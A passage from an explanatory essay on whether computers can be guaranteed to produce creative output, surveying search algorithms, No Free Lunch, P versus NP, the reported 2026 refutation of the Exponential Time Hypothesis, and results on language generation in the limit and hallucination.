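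The theory extends to agents built on language models, so it is relevant to current systems. But it covers only tasks with a checker, and it can predict how long finding a solution will take only if we already know how much information the data share with that solution. Nobody knows this for an unsolved problem. The speed-up is also smallest for the solutions that draw least on earlier work, including some that people would call the most creative.

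In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon adapt a relative of Levin's method to language models, using the model's own probabilities to guide the search. In this family of methods, the limit on search time rises as the probability of the steps leading to a solution falls. The search will be quick if the model assigns the right steps a high probability, but nobody can know that probability before finding the solution.

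A small slowdown is easy to guarantee for a narrow class of problems. Schaul and Schmidhuber tried a language containing two existing SAT solvers. One was fast but never stopped when a formula had no solution, and the other was slower but handled every case. They gave a third of the time to the slower solver, a third to one run of the fast solver, and a third to further runs of the fast solver from different random starting points. The combination never takes more than three times as long as the better solver. They describe an unresolvable trade-off between keeping the slowdown small and keeping the language general rather than biased towards particular problems.

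### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's method has to check a great many answers, so it does badly when checking is slow. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes this limitation and also gets rid of the huge multiplying factor. A user gives Hutter's algorithm, called M, a formal specification of a problem, which can be a slow program that produces the right answers. M then does three things at once:

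- It spends 10% of its time listing every possible proof in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps on an input x.
- It spends another 10% calculating these time limits for the input at hand, to see which program has the lowest.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far, in longer and longer runs.

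Hutter proves that, for every program p with a proof of this kind,

time of M on x ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p are constants that do not depend on x. For large inputs the first term usually dominates, so M takes at most about five times as long as the time limit of the best program that anyone could prove correct. Nobody has to know that program beforehand. Given only the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps, M would discover for itself that some methods need only a multiple of n^2.81 steps. On large enough tables, it would run within a factor of five of them.

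The tables would have to be extremely large. If the shortest proof about p is L bits long, the constant c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows with L². Even a 1,000-bit proof, which would fit in two lines of text, makes c_p larger than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". Any method that avoided exponential running time on all problems whose solutions can be checked quickly would settle the P versus NP question, which is still open.

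For creativity, the restriction to "well-defined" problems in Hutter's title matters more than the constants. He notes that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which include open-ended tasks. A faster computer would not fix this, because M needs a specification before it can start.

### Using people as the standard

One way around a missing specification is to compare the machine with people. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?*, prove that an AI can be as creative as humans if it can properly fit the data human creators produce. They specify a population of creators, such as nineteenth-century painters, and an evaluator. The model receives biographical information about a creator but not the creator's works. It counts as δ-creative if, for a creator drawn at random, the probability that the evaluator cannot tell its work from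 that creator's is at least 1 − δ.

Their theorem gives the size of sample needed to establish this. Suppose that the model fails the comparison for a fraction E of n randomly chosen creators, and that E is less than δ. Then the model is δ-creative, with confidence 1 − t, if

n ≥ ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E)²)

If the model fails for 5% of the sample, the sample must contain at least 922 creators, a practical number, to show with 99% confidence that the model fails for no more than 10% of the population. The formula is valid only if the sample is independent of the model, so a developer could not reuse the creators whose work the model trained on.

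Wang and colleagues clearly specify the probability, the population and the judge. But their theorem applies to a model that has already passed the comparison or is assumed to fit the data well, and it provides no method guaranteed to produce such a model. Passing the comparison also doesn't establish historical novelty, because a model that writes conventional verse can pass if most poets in the population do the same.

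### Whether creativity can be defined

A strong guarantee would need a formal definition of creativity to use in the theorem. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) offers one, in which an object is creative if and only if its scores for newness, surprise and value are all greater than zero. The scores can differ between domains. The formula is exact, but someone has to supply the scores, and for a novel or a research question the value score is the hardest to assign.

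Guerzhoy doubts that a formal definition will capture what people mean by creativity. He treats it as a family resemblance concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a concept whose instances overlap in various ways without sharing any single feature. The usual example is games. Chess, football and patience are all games, but it is hard to name a feature that they share and non-games lack. On this view, a program is creative if human judges consider it creative, and a formal definition would have to be reconstructed from their judgements.

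He suggests that creative programs produce novelty by an intricate process that is neither a straightforward algorithm nor completely random, and that they can be creative in several largely unrelated ways. He compares them to SAT solvers because he thinks good solvers share such features. If some solvers count as creative, defining creativity is at least as hard as the unsolved problem of explaining what makes a solver good.

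Guerzhoy says his argument is different from Rice's theorem, though it may sound similar. The impossibility in Rice's theorem comes from pathological programs that nobody would write, and a researcher could reasonably ignore those. Even with ordinary programs, researchers would need many creative examples and would have to compare them to find what they have in common, which may be too hard in practice.

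Guerzhoy wrote this short argument for ICCC's *Workshop on Theoretical Computer Science and Computational Creativity* (2026), a half-day meeting in Coimbra that asked for one-page abstracts. The comparison with SAT solvers is its weakest part, because a definition need not explain how to do the thing it defines. It is easy to define a good SAT solver as one that quickly solves most formulas of a given kind, even though nobody understands why the good ones do so. Similarly, one could define creative output by its novelty and value without understanding how any program achieves them. The family resemblance argument is stronger, because it applies to the judgement of value itself.

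If Guerzhoy is right, nobody can guarantee creativity in the ordinary sense, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. People can still prove things about an exactly defined substitute, such as acceptance by a proof checker, and then argue informally that the substitute is close enough to creativity. They can also show a program's outputs to judges and estimate how often the judges will approve of later outputs.

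### Guarantees and success rates

An estimate of this kind is a success rate, and a success rate can be very useful without a guarantee. For example, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of formal logic. It proved 38 of them, or 73%, and about half of the proofs took less than a minute each. They wrote that there was "of course, no guarantee" that it would find a proof. The main alternative they had devised, an exhaustive search, did have a guarantee, but it would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

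A success rate depends on the test conditions. The Logic Theorist stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues removed them, it found no proof, and when they restored one useful theorem, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. The 73% success rate therefore applies only to the list of theorems tested, in the order they were presented.

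Repetition can raise a low success rate if a reliable checker is available. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 459 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one will work. But the attempts must be independent, and the chance of success on that particular problem must be above zero. The Logic Theorist always did the same thing given the same task and memory, so rerunning it under those conditions on the 14 theorems it failed to prove would have produced the same failures. A language model varies its attempts, but it may fail every time if it never produces the right idea. Without a reliable checker, somebody has to pick out the good attempt from hundreds of bad ones.

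We have only success rates for human creators too. A publisher who commissions a second novel from a successful author has good evidence that the author can write, but no proof that the book will be good. A physicist's past discoveries do not guarantee another one, least of all in a new field. Publishers and research funders deal with this by backing many people and expecting some to fail.

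## The cost of guaranteed search

Enumeration, Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm all come with guarantees, but they require too much computation to use on hard problems. There may be an efficient method that nobody has found. Mathematicians have proved several results about how efficient a guaranteed search can be, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them than the proofs support.

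### The No Free Lunch theorem

One result that people cite against general-purpose creativity is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search over a finite set of candidates. An unknown function f gives each candidate a value. A search method examines the candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the values it has seen to decide where to look next. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂, and any number m of examined candidates,

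Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is a sequence of m observed values and the sum runs over every possible function from candidates to values. So if every function is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values seen. Blind search does as well as the cleverest method.

Three candidates, a, b and c, make a case that is easy to check by hand. Each is either good (1) or bad (0), so there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions. Method A examines a, then b, then c. Method B adapts to what it finds. It examines c first, then a and then b if c is bad, or b and then a if c is good.

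| Values of a, b, c | Sequence A sees | Sequence B sees | Looks A needs to find a 1 | Looks B needs to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 000 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 001 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |

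Each method produces all eight possible sequences of results exactly once, though for different functions. Both find a good candidate on the first try for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. B gains nothing by adapting, because the next candidate is always good for half of the functions consistent with its results so far and bad for the other half.

The theorem averages over all possible functions, but the problems people care about are a tiny and unusual selection of them, so it doesn't show that no program could be creative in general, as some people infer. Suppose a, b and c are successive drafts of an essay, and revision never makes a good draft bad. Then only four functions are possible: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Whenever there is a good draft, B finds one on its first look, while A needs two looks on average.

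Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. With three candidates and two possible values, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions have this property. The proportion falls quickly as the number of candidates grows.

Scores shuffled in this way would no longer resemble judgements of quality, because similar texts tend to be similar in quality. An editor who knows that a sentence is good can usually infer something about the same sentence with one comma moved. Most of the functions in the average are also too complicated to be the rule a human critic follows, which has to fit into a brain. There are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters, so writing down a typical function that marks each one good or bad would take about 10^143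 bits.

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so if it ruled out general creativity, it would rule out ours. It does rule out any method guaranteed to beat blind search on every possible problem, so anyone who wants to prove a strong guarantee must assume something about the problems. Nobody has managed to state what good theories, jokes and novels have in common that a search could exploit.

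### P versus NP

The No Free Lunch theorem counts how many candidates a method examines, but not how long it spends computing between them. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, counts the time as well. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should care how efficiently something can be computed, not only whether it can be computed at all. Efficiency is the main question for guarantees of creative output, since a computer can already find checkable answers in principle by enumeration.

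P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that a computer can quickly find an answer whenever it can quickly check one. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson informally asks whether brute-force search is sometimes essentially the best algorithm possible.

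The travelling salesman problem shows the difference between finding an answer and checking one. The problem is to decide whether a round trip through a given set of places can stay within a distance limit. Anyone with a map can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Proving that no shorter route exists took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. Adding up the distances in Helsgaun's route confirms that a limit of 855,597 can be met, but no comparably simple check shows that 855,596 is too short.

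Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. (In November 2026, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof by its model Claude of a related conjecture, about calculations built from additions and multiplications. It leaves P versus NP open, and no human mathematician had yet checked it.)

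The connection with creativity goes back to 1956, when the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that looks for proofs of up to n symbols. He thought that if its running time grew only in proportion to n or n², it could replace a mathematician's reasoning about yes-or-no questions. Aaronson wrote in 2006 that if P equalled NP, there would be no special value in "creative leaps", and everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. In his essay "Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP", the complexity theorist Avi Wigderson also treats P versus NP as a question about whether creativity can be automated.

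One argument is that creative leaps impress us because recognising a good idea is much easier than having one. A practical algorithm for all of NP would remove that difference. A mathematician could write a conjecture in formal language and ask for a proof of up to a million symbols, then for a disproof within the same limit. If the algorithm found neither, she would know that neither exists within that limit, whereas ordinary enumeration would take too long to establish this.

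A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. One that takes n^100 steps would need 10^100 steps for an input of only ten symbols. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds checkable answers in polynomial time, with its usual multiplying factor, so a proof that P equals NP might change very little in practice if it didn't provide a faster algorithm.

An efficient algorithm for NP would automate some of science as well as mathematics. *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (cplxphil, 2009) quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow as writing that learning would become easy, because a computer could find the smallest program consistent with the data. No algorithm can find the smallest program in general, but such an algorithm could find the smallest one that finishes within a set time, since a computer can check any candidate by running it. It would therefore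 give Schmidhuber's learner, which earns rewards by compressing its observations, the best compression available within the time limit.

Such an algorithm would work for any task whose solutions a program can check quickly. These tasks include proving theorems, designing a circuit that meets a formal specification, and finding a short theory that reproduces a set of measurements. The algorithm would not work for open-ended tasks such as writing a novel.

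The comparison with Mozart is misleading because an algorithm for NP would work by analysing the checker's code, and a music lover has no code to analyse. If the algorithm can only play tunes to her and ask whether each one is good, finding a single good tune among N candidates may take N questions, even if P equals NP. An engineer could train a program to imitate her taste and then search for the tune it rates highest. That would work only as far as the imitation was accurate, and a powerful search would readily find tunes that the program overrates.

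### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, guaranteed search might be much faster than trying everything. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would limit how much faster it could be. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition lists a value for each of at most three variables and is met when at least one of those variables has its listed value. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP.

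*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis in its original form, which is that for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) × L^O(1), where n is the number of variables and L is the length of the formula. Roughly, each extra variable would multiply the worst-case time by at least some factor greater than 1, and that minimum would be the same for every algorithm. The evidence for this was decades of limited progress. In *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) told his students that after more than 50 years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force in the worst case. By August 2026 the record was a randomised algorithm that takes about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

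On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions. OpenAI's algorithm counts them too and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Both results come with formal proofs in the Lean language. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared within about a month.

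Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for 3-SAT and for the versions with any other fixed number of variables per condition. Dividing the exponent by n gives the cost per variable, log log n / √log n. Under ETH this cost could never fall below some fixed amount. In the new algorithms it tends to zero as n grows, but very slowly.

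The table below compares growth rates at two sizes, for illustration only. It omits smaller factors. For the new algorithms, it sets the unknown constant inside the big-O term to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Steps | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| n³ (a polynomial) | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 1.307^n (the earlier record) | 4 × 10^11 | 10^116 |
| 2^n (trying everything) | 10^30 | 10^301 |
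| 2^(n log log n / √log n) | 10^32 | 10^316 |

At a billion steps a second, the earlier record algorithm would take about seven minutes with 100 variables, and trying every combination of values would take about 40 trillion years. The new formula gives a longer running time than either at these sizes. Even with the constant set to 1, it drops below 2^n only with more than 65,536 variables, and below 1.307^n only with about 2^558 variables.

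The true constants are much less favourable. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. A tighter analysis lowers this to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Nobody could write down such a formula, since the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proves, using a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat the earlier algorithms below about 2^6000 variables. Both companies wrote that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

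The refutation matters for guaranteed search mainly because it removes a supposed limit, and the improvement extends well beyond 3-SAT. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proves that if a simple formal computer can check a candidate answer in t steps, another can carry out the whole search in 2^O(t/√log t) steps. The obvious bound was 2^O(t). Richard Lipton had conjectured a smaller improvement, and that conjecture had remained open.

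Their proof can't use the standard way of turning t steps of checking into a 3-SAT formula, because that produces about t log t variables, and the extra factor of log t more than cancels the saving. Instead, they cut the checking into short stretches and divide the long tapes that the computer reads and writes on into blocks. They then consider every pattern in which the computer could move between blocks from one stretch to the next. For each pattern, they write a separate set of constraints linking the stretches and solve it with the new method. There are many patterns, but few enough that going through them all preserves the saving.

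The speed-up depends on access to the checker's inner workings. A black box, which here includes a human judge, gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. Strassle and Subercaseaux point out that Lipton's conjecture fails for computers that can consult certain black boxes, even a random one.

A saving measured in checking time is also not always a saving under a more natural measure of size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies several problems on networks of n points to which the new results do not evidently apply. Most of them involve finding a set of points that are all connected to one another through the set. A natural formula for this needs on the order of n log n variables, and the saving disappears for the same reason as before.

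Much of the research that relied on ETH also survives in a weaker form. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that had assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Brunner and colleagues disagree with *Wired*, which declared decades of research irrelevant in a headline. They go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new running times are consistent with this because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99. Many older hardness proofs still work under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

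P versus NP is still open too, and a running time such as 2^(n^0.99) would be far from polynomial. In an interview reproduced in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expected the result to have immediate consequences for almost no one outside his field. His colleague Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, thought it opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing. The refutation of ETH is a reason to distrust arguments that an efficient guarantee is impossible merely because nobody has found one, but it does not provide such a guarantee.

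### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that learning from data would not produce an AGI either. Language models are built this way rather than by exhaustive search, and the data could supply the structure that a blind search lacks. But in the paper's thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia works in ideal conditions and still fails.

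1. Human behaviour forms a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might appropriately do in it. The engineer can draw as many pairs as she has time for, free of errors.
2. She succeeds if, in polynomial time, she finds a program below a given size that behaves appropriately noticeably more often than random choice would.
3. A certain problem about data is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no program of reasonable size does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to decide which is true.
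4. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve this problem. One could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first alternative would be true.
5. No fast algorithm, even a randomised one, solves every problem in NP.

The engineer would then have no fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that look like human cognition without capturing it.

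The first two premises make the engineer's task easier than it would be in practice, since real data contain errors and most people would expect an AGI to do much better than chance. The fifth is a standard assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH does not affect it, because the argument requires only that hard problems take more than polynomial time.

Guerzhoy, who also doubts that creativity has a formal definition, replied in November 2024 in a paper on barriers to such proofs. He objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The fourth premise requires the engineer's method to work on any examples, including ones constructed to disguise a hard problem in NP. But the engineer needs only a method that works on human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behaviour resembles the disguised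 problems.

Without that step, the argument would also rule out tasks that programs can already do. If the labels that people give to pictures of handwritten digits replaced human behaviour in the argument, it would imply that recognising digits better than chance is intractable, yet programs learned to do this decades ago. They succeed because pictures of digits have a great deal of structure and the programs don't have to learn arbitrary labels.

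Hard problems in human behaviour would support van Rooij and colleagues' argument only if people handle them well. A defender could point out that human behaviour is much more varied than digit recognition and might include hard problems, such as the 3-SAT puzzles people sometimes face. But people fail at large 3-SAT puzzles, so a program that also failed at them would be behaving just as a human does.

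Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that learning such behaviour is hard. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others when several fit the data. A system whose biases happen to suit human behaviour might learn it quickly while failing on nearly everything else, much as method B did well on the essay drafts but gained nothing across all eight functions.

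Anyone trying to prove that learning will succeed faces the same barriers. A guarantee would need a precise description of the behaviour to be learned, including creative work, and a proof that the particular system's biases suit that behaviour. Nobody has either for today's language models. Their success at many tasks is evidence that human behaviour has structure they can learn, but it does not prove that they will learn all of it.

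## Generating new and valid output from examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a program can see examples from an unknown set, make finitely many mistakes, and from then on produce only new members of the set. They assumed nothing about how common each example is or the order the examples arrive in. This guarantees valid and new output, but the generator may have to give up breadth to achieve it.

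### The generation game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the problem as a game between a generator and an adversary.

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages. A language can be any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the valid proofs in a formal system.
2. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target.
3. At each step, the adversary reveals one string from the target. It can use any order, but it has to reveal every string in the target eventually.
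4. The generator answers with a string that the adversary has not revealed. Nobody tells it whether the answer belongs to the target.

The generator succeeds if, after some step, all its answers belong to the target. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, such as number 7, but it can't check whether the string belongs to the target.

One algorithm wins this game for every countable list of candidates, which can be infinite as long as each candidate has a number (1, 2, 3 and so on). This condition excludes little of practical interest, because all possible computer programs can be numbered, and so can all the sets that programs can define.

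The result surprised people because a harder version of the game, in which the learner has to name the target, was known to be impossible for all but a few interesting lists. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can always name the target, even for the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it.

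Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the difference between identifying a target and generating from it using sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some candidates start at a particular number and run upwards forever, and others run forever in both directions. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "every whole number from 0 up", because that may be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "every whole number from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Continued forever, this reveals every whole number, positive and negative, so the target is the two-way sequence and the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times. Generating is easier, because a generator that has seen 5 and 8 can answer 11, 14 and 17, which belong to every candidate that contains 5 and 8.

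### An example with multiples

Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the adversary has revealed 12, 24 and 60. Six candidates contain all three numbers: the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Every multiple of 12 belongs to all six, so the generator can safely answer 36, 48 or 72.

These answers are always valid, but they may leave out most of the target. The multiples of 12 are half of the multiples of 6, a quarter of the multiples of 3 and only a twelfth of all the positive whole numbers. A generator that risked invalid answers could output 7, which would be valid in only one of the six cases, when the target contains every positive whole number.

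For this list the loss of breadth is temporary, because the generator can also identify the target. If the target is the multiples of 4, the adversary must reveal the number 4 at some step. From then on, the greatest common divisor of the revealed numbers is 4. A generator that always guesses the multiples of this divisor will therefore end up with the right target and can produce all of it, though it can never verify this guess.

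The problem becomes permanent if the list changes in a way adapted from another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples. Each candidate now consists of the multiples of some number plus any finite collection of stray numbers. The target could be the multiples of a million plus the strays 12, 24 and 60. However many examples the generator has seen, no new number is certain to be in the target.

The generator can still win by doubling the largest number it has seen. There are only finitely many strays, so from some point on the largest revealed number will be a multiple, and so will its double. But these correct answers may cover almost none of the target. If the target is all the positive whole numbers, and the adversary alternates between the smallest number it hasn't revealed and the next power of ten, the generator will answer 20, 200, 2,000 and so on. The share of the target that these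 answers make up shrinks towards zero.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm can have the same defect. At step t it looks at the first t candidates and discards any that lack a revealed string. It then keeps a remaining candidate only if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it. Each set it keeps is therefore contained in the one before, and the algorithm picks its output from the smallest.

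After three steps have revealed 12, 24 and 60, the algorithm considers the multiples of 1, 2 and 3. It keeps the first two and outputs 2, which is wrong if the target is the multiples of 12. If the adversary continues to reveal only multiples of 12, from step 12 onward the chain consists of the multiples of 1, 2 and 12, and every output is valid.

The method works for any countable list because each earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole target lacks at least one of the target's strings. The adversary must eventually reveal that string, and the algorithm then discards the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, the target is in the chain, and the smallest set in the chain lies inside the target. But the algorithm never determines which set in the chain is the target, so it has to keep moving to smaller ones. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) note in *Density Measures for Language Generation*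 that its output can shrink to a vanishing fraction of the target. They compare this to mode collapse, the tendency of some trained generators to produce only a few kinds of output, and to the worry that chatbots are making writing styles more alike.

### How much breadth a valid generator can have

The strictest requirement is exact breadth, which means that after some point the generator can produce every unseen string in the target and nothing outside it. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that a large class of generators, including those that predict text one piece at a time, cannot achieve this for most lists of candidates. Their *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the result to all generators by showing that exact breadth is possible if and only if a learner could identify the target in the limit.

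Exact breadth is possible for the plain list of multiples but not for the list with strays. If a generator saw 12, 24 and 60 and then produced any positive whole number, it would be wrong nearly all the time if the target were the multiples of a million plus those three strays. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps with some lists, but Kalavasis and colleagues show that even this weaker breadth is impossible for the regular languages.

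Kleinberg and Wei ask for less. They put the strings of the target K in a fixed order and measure the lower density of the generator's output O:

lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N

A generator's lower density is the lowest level to which its share of the target language's first N strings keeps returning as N grows. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable list of languages. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised this to 1/2 and showed that no algorithm can do better.

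The limit of one half arises mostly because the adversary reveals one string for each string the generator produces, and so can take about half of them first. This would happen even to a generator given the target from the start, so by this measure, having to learn the target makes no difference in the long run. If the generator may produce C strings for each one revealed, the limit becomes C/(C + 1), or 90% with nine strings.

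A generator might cover half of the target overall and still produce almost nothing on some topic or in some style. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target nearly empty. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, show that the best guaranteed coverage of every large region can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list. When the strings vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator, because a better guarantee for one possible target can mean a worse one for another. Coverage of each region matters more for creativity than overall coverage does, since people often want new ideas in areas that have few.

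### Allowing repeats and rare mistakes

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) restates the trade-off in terms of recall, the share of the target that the generator ever produces, and precision, the share of its output that is valid. Under a strict novelty constraint, the generator may never produce a string that it or the adversary has already produced. The adversary can then make strings unavailable to the generator by revealing them first, which again limits recall to one half.

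Recall can reach 1 if the adversary reveals the whole target and a fixed share of the output, however small, may be repeats. But the generator does this by copying strings the adversary revealed first, which adds no novelty.

Allowing occasional mistakes helps more when the adversary keeps part of the target hidden forever. Suppose the adversary reveals only a steady 10% of the target. A generator that must eventually stop making mistakes has a guaranteed recall of 5%, half of what the adversary reveals. Strauss and colleagues prove that if mistakes may continue forever but become increasingly rare, a generator can reach a recall of at least 90% while its precision tends to 1, even under the strict novelty constraint.

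The generator does this by answering safely at most steps and exploring at a few, for example steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At an exploring step, it produces the next string in a list of all possible strings. Only 19 of the first million steps are exploring steps, so mistakes there hardly affect precision, yet the generator will eventually produce every string that the adversary has hidden. This is exhaustive search again, but so slow that, on this schedule, the generator would finish exploring the texts of 100 characters at about step 2^(10^143).

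Allowing rare mistakes also makes more problems solvable. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove that some collections cannot be generated if mistakes must eventually stop, but can be if mistakes only have to become vanishingly rare. For any higher error rate, they construct a collection that requires at least that rate. They also describe a collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these collections are too large for even an infinite numbered list, so they contain targets that no program could define. The results of Strauss and colleagues are therefore more relevant to practical generators.

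### Innovation and hallucination

The game leaves out probabilities. Other research uses them to study how often a language model should be expected to hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false statements.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study models that are calibrated, meaning that the statements a model produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the source of its training text. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. For facts of this kind, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least roughly

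(share of training facts that occur exactly once) − (the model's miscalibration)

apart from some terms that are usually small. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training facts occur only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further facts from the same source would be ones the model has not seen. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, and nearly all plausible unseen statements are false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as an example, because for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

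Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model can avoid it by giving up calibration, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts such as 572 < 120523 wrong, because it can learn the rule behind them.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration but still say new things. They answer that, under certain assumptions, it almost certainly could not. Their definitions are:

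- The source is a probability distribution over a finite set of statements. The facts are the statements to which it gives a positive probability.
- A hallucination is any statement that is not a fact in this sense.
- The training data are a random sample from the source, and U is the set of statements that do not appear in the sample.
- A model innovates if it gives any positive probability to statements in U, and it hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to hallucinations.

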